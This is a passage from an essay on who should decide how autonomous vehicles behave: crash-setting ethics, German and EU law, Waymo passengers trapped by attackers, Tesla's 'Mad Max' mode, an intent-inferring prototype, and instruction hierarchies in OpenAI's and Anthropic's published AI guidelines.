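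The number of ethical theories that support a policy is also limited evidence for it. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people who did not know their own position often chose what a utilitarian would choose. If contractualism and utilitarianism overlap this much, their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent theories. A two-to-one majority of theories also does not answer the Kantian objection that it is wrong to trade one person's life for others'. A policy that several theories support does have a political advantage, because more people can find a reason of their own to accept it.

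Savulescu and colleagues reject letting people program their own cars, partly because of the collective action problem that Gogoll and Müller describe. They also warn that people would favour those like themselves. If most users did so, members of a minority would face danger from most of the cars around them. This is a strong objection to settings that sort strangers into groups, but it doesn't apply to two elderly friends who want to give up their own protection to save a child. Most ethical theories permit people to risk their lives for others, so if surveys found that the public wanted to allow this, that preference would probably do well under CREP.

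### Why a legislature might be entitled to decide

Bracanović doubts that voting can justify a mandatory crash setting, because a majority can be wrong. He argues that a referendum on abortion or capital punishment does not settle whether the practice is right, and he expects crash settings to divide people similarly.

A vote doesn't settle the moral question, but a legislature can have authority without being right, just as a patient can have authority over her treatment while making a bad choice. Defenders of that authority have to explain why citizens who lost the vote should accept the result.

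Himmelreich argues that how autonomous cars should behave is a political problem as well as a moral one, because people with different values have to live under common rules. On this view, a fair procedure gives the losing side a reason to comply, because they had the same say as everyone else, including pedestrians, and can campaign to change the law. The procedure is still imperfect, since children cannot vote and companies can afford lobbyists.

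A fair vote isn't always enough, because a majority could vote to put its own ethnic group first. In 2021, the philosophers Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt applied Rawls's political theory to autonomous driving. They also require a law to meet the standard of *public reason*, which means the state must justify it with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies can all accept. Under this standard, a legislature could not require cars to minimise deaths on the ground that utilitarianism is true, or forbid them to swerve into anyone on the ground that God forbids it. It could appeal to the idea that everyone's safety matters equally.

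Such reasons may be too general to determine a single rule. Someone who thinks everyone's safety matters equally might want the car to save the larger group or to give each group the same chance. Public reason excludes the ethnic preference, but the legislature may have to vote on the remaining rules.

Public reason leaves individuals more freedom than it might seem to, because it limits the grounds on which the state may coerce people, not their grounds for running their own lives. A devout passenger may believe that her faith requires her to die rather than kill a child. The legislature could not impose that sacrifice on everyone for religious reasons, but it could let her make it. But a passenger who wants priority over pedestrians is asking them to accept more danger, and "it's my life" is a poor reason to give them, since they could say the same.

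A legislature could also authorise personal settings by statute. Users would then have legal authority over their cars' behaviour, but a later legislature could take it away. By contrast, a law that denied Jane's claim to have her defibrillator turned off would wrong her even if the legislature had followed every procedure.

### The German rules on unavoidable crashes

Germany is the best test of these ideas because an official commission wrote ethical rules there before parliament legislated. A minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, so its authority did not come from an election. Its members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the president of Germany's largest motoring club, but no member was there to represent pedestrians or cyclists. According to Traffic Technology Today, the German Cabinet then adopted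 an action plan to implement the Commission's results.

The Commission's twenty rules put human life above animals and property. For unavoidable crashes, one rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, and people involved in creating traffic risks may not sacrifice those who are not involved. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

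The Commission reconciles the last two ideas by considering when the decision is made. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that minimises injuries may be in everyone's interest. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. It says the comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

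That condition is very hard to meet. In the three-against-one crash described earlier, a rule that minimises deaths helps someone who never rides in a car more than someone who sometimes does, and it can leave a solitary commuter worse off. If it does, the rule fails even a looser version of the condition, which requires only that everyone gain something.

The Commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several once the victims are identifiable. It follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The members could not agree about cases, such as that of Foot's trolley driver, in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

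### Why the Commission called a state's choice paternalistic

The Commission imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or drive on and risk killing them. If a programmer decides instead, the choice may be correct, but someone else has still made it for the person in the car. The Commission concludes that people would no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death. It warns that a state prescribing the "correct" course would act "in a very paternalistic manner".

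As in the case of Steve in the tunnel, the state is paternalistic if it forbids the driver to sacrifice himself, but not if it sends him over the cliff for the children's good.

The argument seems to favour a personal setting, because the driver could then record his own answer, but none of the Commission's twenty rules provides for such a setting. This may be because the Commission had doubts about judging a crash in advance, which apply to a user at home as much as to a programmer.

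The rules clearly exclude a personal setting that sorts people by age. They also ban sacrificing people who are not involved, which a setting that favours passengers would violate at least when the victim is a child playing on the pavement. It is less clear whether the ban protects another motorist, who also helps to create the risks of traffic.

A setting that sacrifices the passenger has a better chance of being permissible. The Commission holds that nobody may impose a duty of self-sacrifice on a car's user, but a user who chooses this setting accepts the sacrifice voluntarily. However, the Commission also classifies every killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, and it does not say whether the victim's consent would change that.

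The rules leave people other choices. Under Rule 6, making fully automated transport compulsory is ethically questionable, and TUM's interview with Lütge also covers why nobody should have to give up control of a car. The Commission holds that personal autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable choices, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit. It compares a car that won't start for a tired driver with a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine. A patient who skips his pills mainly endangers himself, but a tired driver may kill someone else. The Commission accepts that legislatures might consider such restrictions, and its principle of balancing freedom against other people's safety gives them good reason to.

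### German and European law

In 2021, the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless operation. The amendment is meant to provide a legal framework for Level 4 automation, in which a car can do all the driving under set conditions without anyone on board watching the road (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021, *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*).

Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above other interests. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Parliament made the Commission's ban on sorting people legally binding, although many of the Moral Machine's visitors would have spared the young. Parliament did not adopt the rule about people who are not involved, or decide whether a car should minimise deaths.

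That may leave room for a setting that favours passengers, because sitting in a car isn't obviously a personal characteristic. Bigman and Gray, for example, class age and gender as personal features, but treat whether someone is inside or outside the car as a feature of the situation. A court might still find that such a setting violates the constitution's protection of human dignity.

European law is clearer. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also bans weighting by personal characteristics, and it forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. Egoistic mode would break this rule, as would any setting above 0.5 on the dial that Contissa and colleagues describe. The rule would not stop a car from putting its passengers second. But the regulation also requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants,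 so a manufacturer that offered an altruistic mode would have to persuade the authorities that a passenger may waive this protection.

Neither law gives users a crash setting. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, state authorities approve the area where it operates, and a *technical supervisor*, who may be outside the vehicle, must be able to switch the driving system off. A manufacturer offering passengers a choice of settings would have to get every one approved.

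These requirements suit companies with fleets of taxis or shuttles better than private owners. A briefing by the Bundestag's research service (2026) describes Germany as an international pioneer in this area of law. German law also allows Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some situations but require a driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, proposes changing the Act and its implementing ordinance to make Level 4 functions realistic in private cars. If parliament agreed, manufacturers would sell such cars directly to the people who ride in them, and would have more reason to ask what settings those people want.

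## What users may decide in systems now in use

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run driverless taxis, and none of the controls they describe to passengers is an ethics setting. Passengers choose where the car goes and can tell it to stop. The companies decide almost everything else, including what the car does when someone outside tries to hurt the people in it.

### Three passengers and a man outside

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a March New York Times report, reports that he punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car did not move because self-driving cars are designed to stop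 when a person is close by. Waymo's support staff told the passengers that the company would not manually direct the car away while someone stood near it, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, a cheering crowd distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

According to SFist's summary, support also told them that no override was available. Waymo had either chosen not to build in a way to move the car or adopted a policy against moving it, so the company had made the decision before the man arrived.

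Fulop's claim to be driven away is stronger than the passenger's claim to be saved in the tunnel problem. The child in the tunnel problem has done nothing wrong and can't get out of the way, whereas the man in San Francisco created the danger and could have removed any risk to himself by stepping back. Most legal systems let people use proportionate force against an attacker, and a taxi driver would probably have driven off. If a legislature capped how heavily passengers may weigh their own lives against a stranger's, it would have good reason to relax the cap when the stranger is attacking them.

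The attacker still has some claim not to be hurt, since the force must be proportionate. If the doors and windows were going to hold, running him over would have been excessive. Support staff in effect took this view when they told the passengers to rely on the locks. Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of alternating. Nobody could be sure at the time who was right, but Fulop and his companions would have suffered if the support staff were wrong.

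The bystanders had a much stronger claim not to be hit than the attacker did. SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have struck him or a pedestrian. The pedestrian is in the same position as the child in the tunnel. The people who cheered behaved badly, but they had done nothing that would justify hitting them.

Waymo's spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but rare, and said the technology can fundamentally improve road safety. Waymo (2026) reported in September 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the reduction results from its cars not moving when people are near. But pedestrians clearly benefit from a car that reliably stops for them, and a few frightening incidents would not outweigh a large reduction in injuries if Waymo had to choose.

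A better reason for the policy is that software may be unable to tell an attacker from someone who needs help. A man who bangs on a window and shouts may want to rob the passengers, or he may have seen a child behind the car. A human driver can get this wrong too, but a rule written by Waymo would apply to every such encounter in its fleet.

The policy becomes riskier for passengers as more people learn about it. Knowing that a Waymo will wait for them helps pedestrians, but it also helps anyone who wants to trap the car's passengers. KQED reported that in 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes another case, in which a man tried a stopped car's door handle, pulled out a knife and waved it before walking off.

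### Riders who felt safer without a driver

Amina Green, the woman in the 2024 video, felt like "a sitting duck" while the men stood there. She still felt safer in a Waymo than with a ride-hailing service, because some human drivers had made her uneasy, for instance by watching YouTube at the wheel.

Anders Sorman-Nilsson, who writes about technology, reached a similar view after five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. The car kept its doors shut and its cameras recorded the men, who gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told the New York Times that he had felt safe inside. A driver might have panicked and escalated the situation, or made him hand over his wallet.

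These riders' experiences show that a driver who can rescue a passenger also has power over her and may misuse it. A good driver might have got Fulop away from his attacker, but Green was thinking of drivers she had met. Neither her view nor Sorman-Nilsson's conflicts with Fulop's complaint, because a rider can prefer a driverless car and still want some way to make it leave.

### Who could give the order to move

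The obvious proposal is a button that lets passengers make the car drive off when they feel threatened. Some passengers would misuse it, for instance to push through a protest or hurry a slow pedestrian. Others might press it in good faith without having seen the person behind the car.

A more limited button could avoid most of this. A policy of not moving while someone is near the car is broader than a policy of not hitting anyone, since a man punching a side window may not be in the car's path. The button could let the passenger tell the car to leave slowly by any clear route, without letting the passenger override the software's check that the route was clear. Some risk would remain, because a person clinging to a door could fall under a wheel, but most of it would be to someone who had chosen to hold on. The button would have been little use to Sorman-Nilsson, who was surrounded.

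Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is "the captain of the ship", who steers but also deals with whatever else happens, and that a computer that can only navigate traffic leaves nobody to do the rest of that job. He doubts that call-centre staff could do it by driving remotely, because they would probably need more time to understand the situation than the rider has. He thinks a highly skilled team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, but that the industry isn't ready to say who would be responsible for their actions.

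His point about time is right in the case of the man with the knife, who was gone in moments, but less persuasive in the case of Fulop, who waited six minutes. In that time, a specialist with access to the car's cameras could have seen whether there was a clear way out. She would also have been calmer than the passengers and known more about the car, which are good reasons to give professionals authority. Passengers may therefore have a stronger claim to have someone competent quickly consider moving the car, without a standing rule against it, than to drive it away themselves.

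### What changed after the attack

Fulop said that he would avoid Waymo at night unless the company agreed to intervene when someone threatened its riders. On 28 January 2026, in the same month as the attack, Waymo sent California's utilities regulator an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists new features that let riders adjust the drop-off point during a trip, sound the horn, and request urgent support through a prompt on the in-car screen. These could help, but none of them makes a blocked car drive away. An older Waymo help page advises threatened riders to call 911 and warns that the car may stay still until the police arrive.

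On 9 May, two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in San Francisco's Marina District. According to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, which retells a San Francisco Chronicle report, one man stopped the car at about 3.30 a.m. by grabbing its front bumper, and the two then took turns hitting the windscreen. A remote assistant noticed that the car wasn't moving and decided to call the police. Watson asked whether the company could move the car, but support refused because something was blocking it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* also records the refusal.

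Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted roughly ten minutes and that Watson was unable to honk. It is unclear whether his car lacked the new horn control or he couldn't find it while the windscreen was shattering. Barmann wrote in July that Waymo had not done much about the problem, and the response to Watson suggests that the central policy had not changed between January and May.

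Watson also had no say over the evidence. Waymo refused to give him the car's video, saying he had no proper legal justification for asking. Although Watson had feared for his life, the police classified the attack as malicious mischief, and Barmann explains that they could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges over its damaged car.

### A driver who chooses to go faster

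Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can choose a speed profile, a choice that robotaxi passengers lack. Despite its name, the software is an assistance system, and the driver must watch the road and intervene if necessary. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", which drives more aggressively than the others. Some drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that Tesla reposted a message that described the car weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended the mode to people who were running late.

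The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for more information and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic safety laws.

That statement makes the driver responsible for obeying the law, but it doesn't give her permission to break it. She has no more right to speed than someone driving an old car with no software. Authority, control and responsibility are still far better matched in her case than in that of a passenger who sets an Ethical Knob and falls asleep, because she selects the profile, can brake at any moment, and answers for what happens.

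Even if a driver is "fully responsible", others may be responsible too. Earlier the same month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the software. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six reports, a car went through a red light and then crashed into other vehicles. The agency said the software had "induced" behaviour that violated traffic laws. It could hardly investigate this as a vehicle problem if drivers alone were to blame. Contissa and colleagues would likewise hold both the user and the manufacturer liable for an illegal crash setting.

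The wider investigation continued after the questions about Mad Max, and in December 2025 NHTSA told Tesla that it now knew of about 80 alleged violations. Since the investigation covers the software as a whole, that count doesn't show whether drivers who chose faster profiles caused more violations.

A faster profile also makes the driver's supervision harder. A driver who travels ten miles on a clear highway at 80 miles an hour instead of 65 saves about 1 minute 44 seconds. If she takes a second and a half to notice a mistake and react, the car covers about 54 metres in that time instead of 44. It also has about 50 per cent more energy to lose before it stops. She must answer for choosing the faster profile, but it makes her less able to prevent harm, and much of the added danger is to people in other cars.

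A robotaxi passenger who could select Mad Max would be in an even worse position to make that choice. She would have no brake pedal to correct the software's mistakes and, at least in Britain, would be unlikely to be criminally liable for its driving. She would save time, while other people would bear most of the risk and the company would be held responsible.

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco have become more aggressive, Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. They used to wait politely at stop signs and let other cars in, but by September 2025 a startup founder driving behind two of them compared their style to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver. Waymo controls driving style through its software, so a passenger who preferred the earlier style could not simply select it, although a gentler ride is one of the safer things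 to let a passenger choose.

### Stopping, changing course and getting out

Most of the commands available to passengers end or redirect the trip. The table lists features from Waymo's letter and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

| Service | What a passenger can do | How the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Press Pull Over in the app or on the screen, adjust the drop-off point, sound the horn, signal an urgent need | The software finds a safe place |
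| Tesla Cybercab | Choose Pull Over in the app or on the touchscreen, or press an overhead Stop button | The car responds to the passenger's command |
| Zoox | Press an overhead emergency call button | Support staff bring the car to a safe stopping point |

A passenger who tells a car to stop has a good claim to be obeyed. She is asking the company to stop carrying her, much as a patient asks a doctor to stop treatment, and she shouldn't need to give a reason. If the car kept driving because its maker disagreed with her, it would be holding her against her will.

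Passengers who can tell a car to stop don't also have to choose where it stops. A car that halted in the middle of a fast road could cause a crash behind it, so it makes sense for the software to pick the spot. Even a careful stop can harm other people. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained that immobilised Waymos had blocked key streets after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 and brought traffic to a standstill. A stopped robotaxi could also block an ambulance, which is a reason to make the car move on once the passenger has got out.

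Passengers also need to be able to find the command and know what it will do. Engadget tells Waymo riders who can't find Pull Over to look in the display's cabin preferences, which is an odd place for something they may need in a hurry. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* reports that some riders complained a Waymo wouldn't let them out while other drivers honked at them. Waymo replied that the riders had pressed Pull Over themselves and could have got out safely at any time. If both accounts are honest, the riders didn't know they could get out.

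The simplest decision a passenger can make is to leave the car, which doesn't require the software's approval. Getting out protects passengers when the car itself is the danger, but is almost useless when the danger is someone standing next to it. When a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and the gates came down around it, the two people inside got out, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The empty car then reversed and broke through a gate. Fulop also considered running, but his attacker was trying to open the doors.

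The company can end a trip as well. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds inside, who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. If their behaviour frightened or endangered people on the street, the company had a good reason to overrule its customers. The case also shows that Waymo will stop a car based on its own judgement of what is happening nearby, though it is much more reluctant to make a car move. This is reasonable in ordinary traffic, where a stationary car seldom hurts anyone, but it leaves a passenger unprotected when an attacker wants the car to stay put.

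### Wishes that nobody stated

A taxi driver may slow down for a passenger who looks ill without being asked. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Intent2Drive, a research prototype designed to do the same. Its input is a written record of the passenger's words, personal attributes, emotional and physical state, behaviour and situation. A language model uses this record to infer the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, travel preference and tolerance for risk. It then outputs a destination and one of three driving styles (aggressive, standard or conservative), which guide the choice of route and the car's path along it.

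Luo and colleagues built the records from questionnaires and interviews with 226 adults, and added an equal number of variants written by another language model. They tested the system on 240 real records not used in training. The system chose the right driving style 85 per cent of the time and the right destination 81 per cent. In about 35 of the 240 cases, it would have driven in a style the passenger didn't want.

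Even that accuracy may be hard to reproduce in a car. When the model had only the passenger's words, its accuracy averaged 51 per cent across destination and style. Adding the passenger's attributes, internal state, behaviour and any emergency raised this to 59 per cent. It rose to 83 per cent when Luo and colleagues also added a description of the scenario, but the description can contain much of the answer. In one, a tired housekeeper is "seeking a smooth and restful trip home". A real car would have to infer that from its cameras and microphones, which the prototype doesn't use. The team also hasn't tested the prototype with passengers in a vehicle.

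Even a nearly perfect inference about what a user wants would not show that the user had decided to act on that wish. Jane, the dying patient in Millar's example, asked her doctors to turn off her defibrillator. If the device had instead inferred from her sleep and mood that she no longer wanted resuscitation, and switched itself off, that would have been outrageous even if the inference was correct, because she might have had the wish and decided not to act on it. A right to decide includes the right to leave a wish unspoken, and a device that acted on the wish anyway would take that decision away from her.

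An inferred wish is better understood as evidence of what someone wants. It can justify acting for her when asking is impossible or pointless. Doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what she would probably want, but they stop presuming when she wakes up and speaks. In one of the prototype's examples, a nauseous passenger says she wishes the car would slow down a little or make a stop. The system changes her destination to a safe place at the roadside and chooses conservative driving. Slowing down at once seems right because she loses little if the guess is wrong, but the car could ask whether she wants to stop before it abandons her trip.

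Another example shows why a passenger's request should have priority over what the system infers from her situation. A mother with a one-month-old baby urgently needs to reach a hospital after a family accident, but she asks for an absolutely gentle ride. A system that relied only on her situation might hurry. The prototype follows her request and drives conservatively.

The aggressive style raises a different problem, because other people bear some of its risk. A passenger who asks a car to hurry has little authority to endanger a cyclist, and one who only looks anxious about the time hasn't asked. If the car hit someone, that second passenger could truthfully say she had chosen nothing, and the company could say it was serving her. Luo and colleagues leave the planner's safety constraints in place, which should rule out the worst behaviour. But they note that two people who prefer "aggressive"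 driving may disagree about following distance or overtaking. The label doesn't specify these details, which matter most to people outside the car, so the engineers decide them.

Robotaxi companies already act on what they infer about passengers' health. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on a six-minute ride. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride ended. He said this made him more likely to use Waymo. The assistant was right to ask first and to presume he needed help only when he didn't answer.

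Most of these presumptions are wrong. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and an emergency services commander said that only about 3 per cent of them lead to a hospital trip. A false alarm does a sleeping passenger little harm, while a missed heart attack could kill him, so it is reasonable to call even when an emergency is unlikely. But the crew that wakes him may be needed elsewhere, so a policy that seems generous to passengers can, like an aggressive driving style, put people outside the car at risk.

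### Whose instructions a software agent follows

AI assistants that write code or send emails also raise the question of who decides how a system acts, and their makers have published answers. A company often builds its product on another company's model and gives the assistant instructions before the user does. OpenAI calls the company that builds the product the "developer", and Anthropic calls it the "operator".

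The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's fundamental rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A web page or email that the assistant reads has no authority. Defaults rank below the user's instructions and apply until someone changes them. Users can change some defaults only by explicitly asking, but context alone can override others, called guidelines. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many rules as possible guidelines, to empower users and avoid paternalism. The assistant can therefore change its language based on a wish it infers, where a wrong guess does little harm.

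Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. The order reflects each party's role, responsibility and accountability. Operators, for instance, agree to usage policies and accept responsibility for how people use their products. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against them. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, and should direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

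Users can change some of Claude's defaults, for instance by asking for crude language or harsh feedback. Under Claude's constitution, requests to unlock behaviour should get more scrutiny than requests to be more careful, much as a car might let a passenger ask for gentler driving but not faster driving. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people who give it no instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation, though it doesn't represent their interests.
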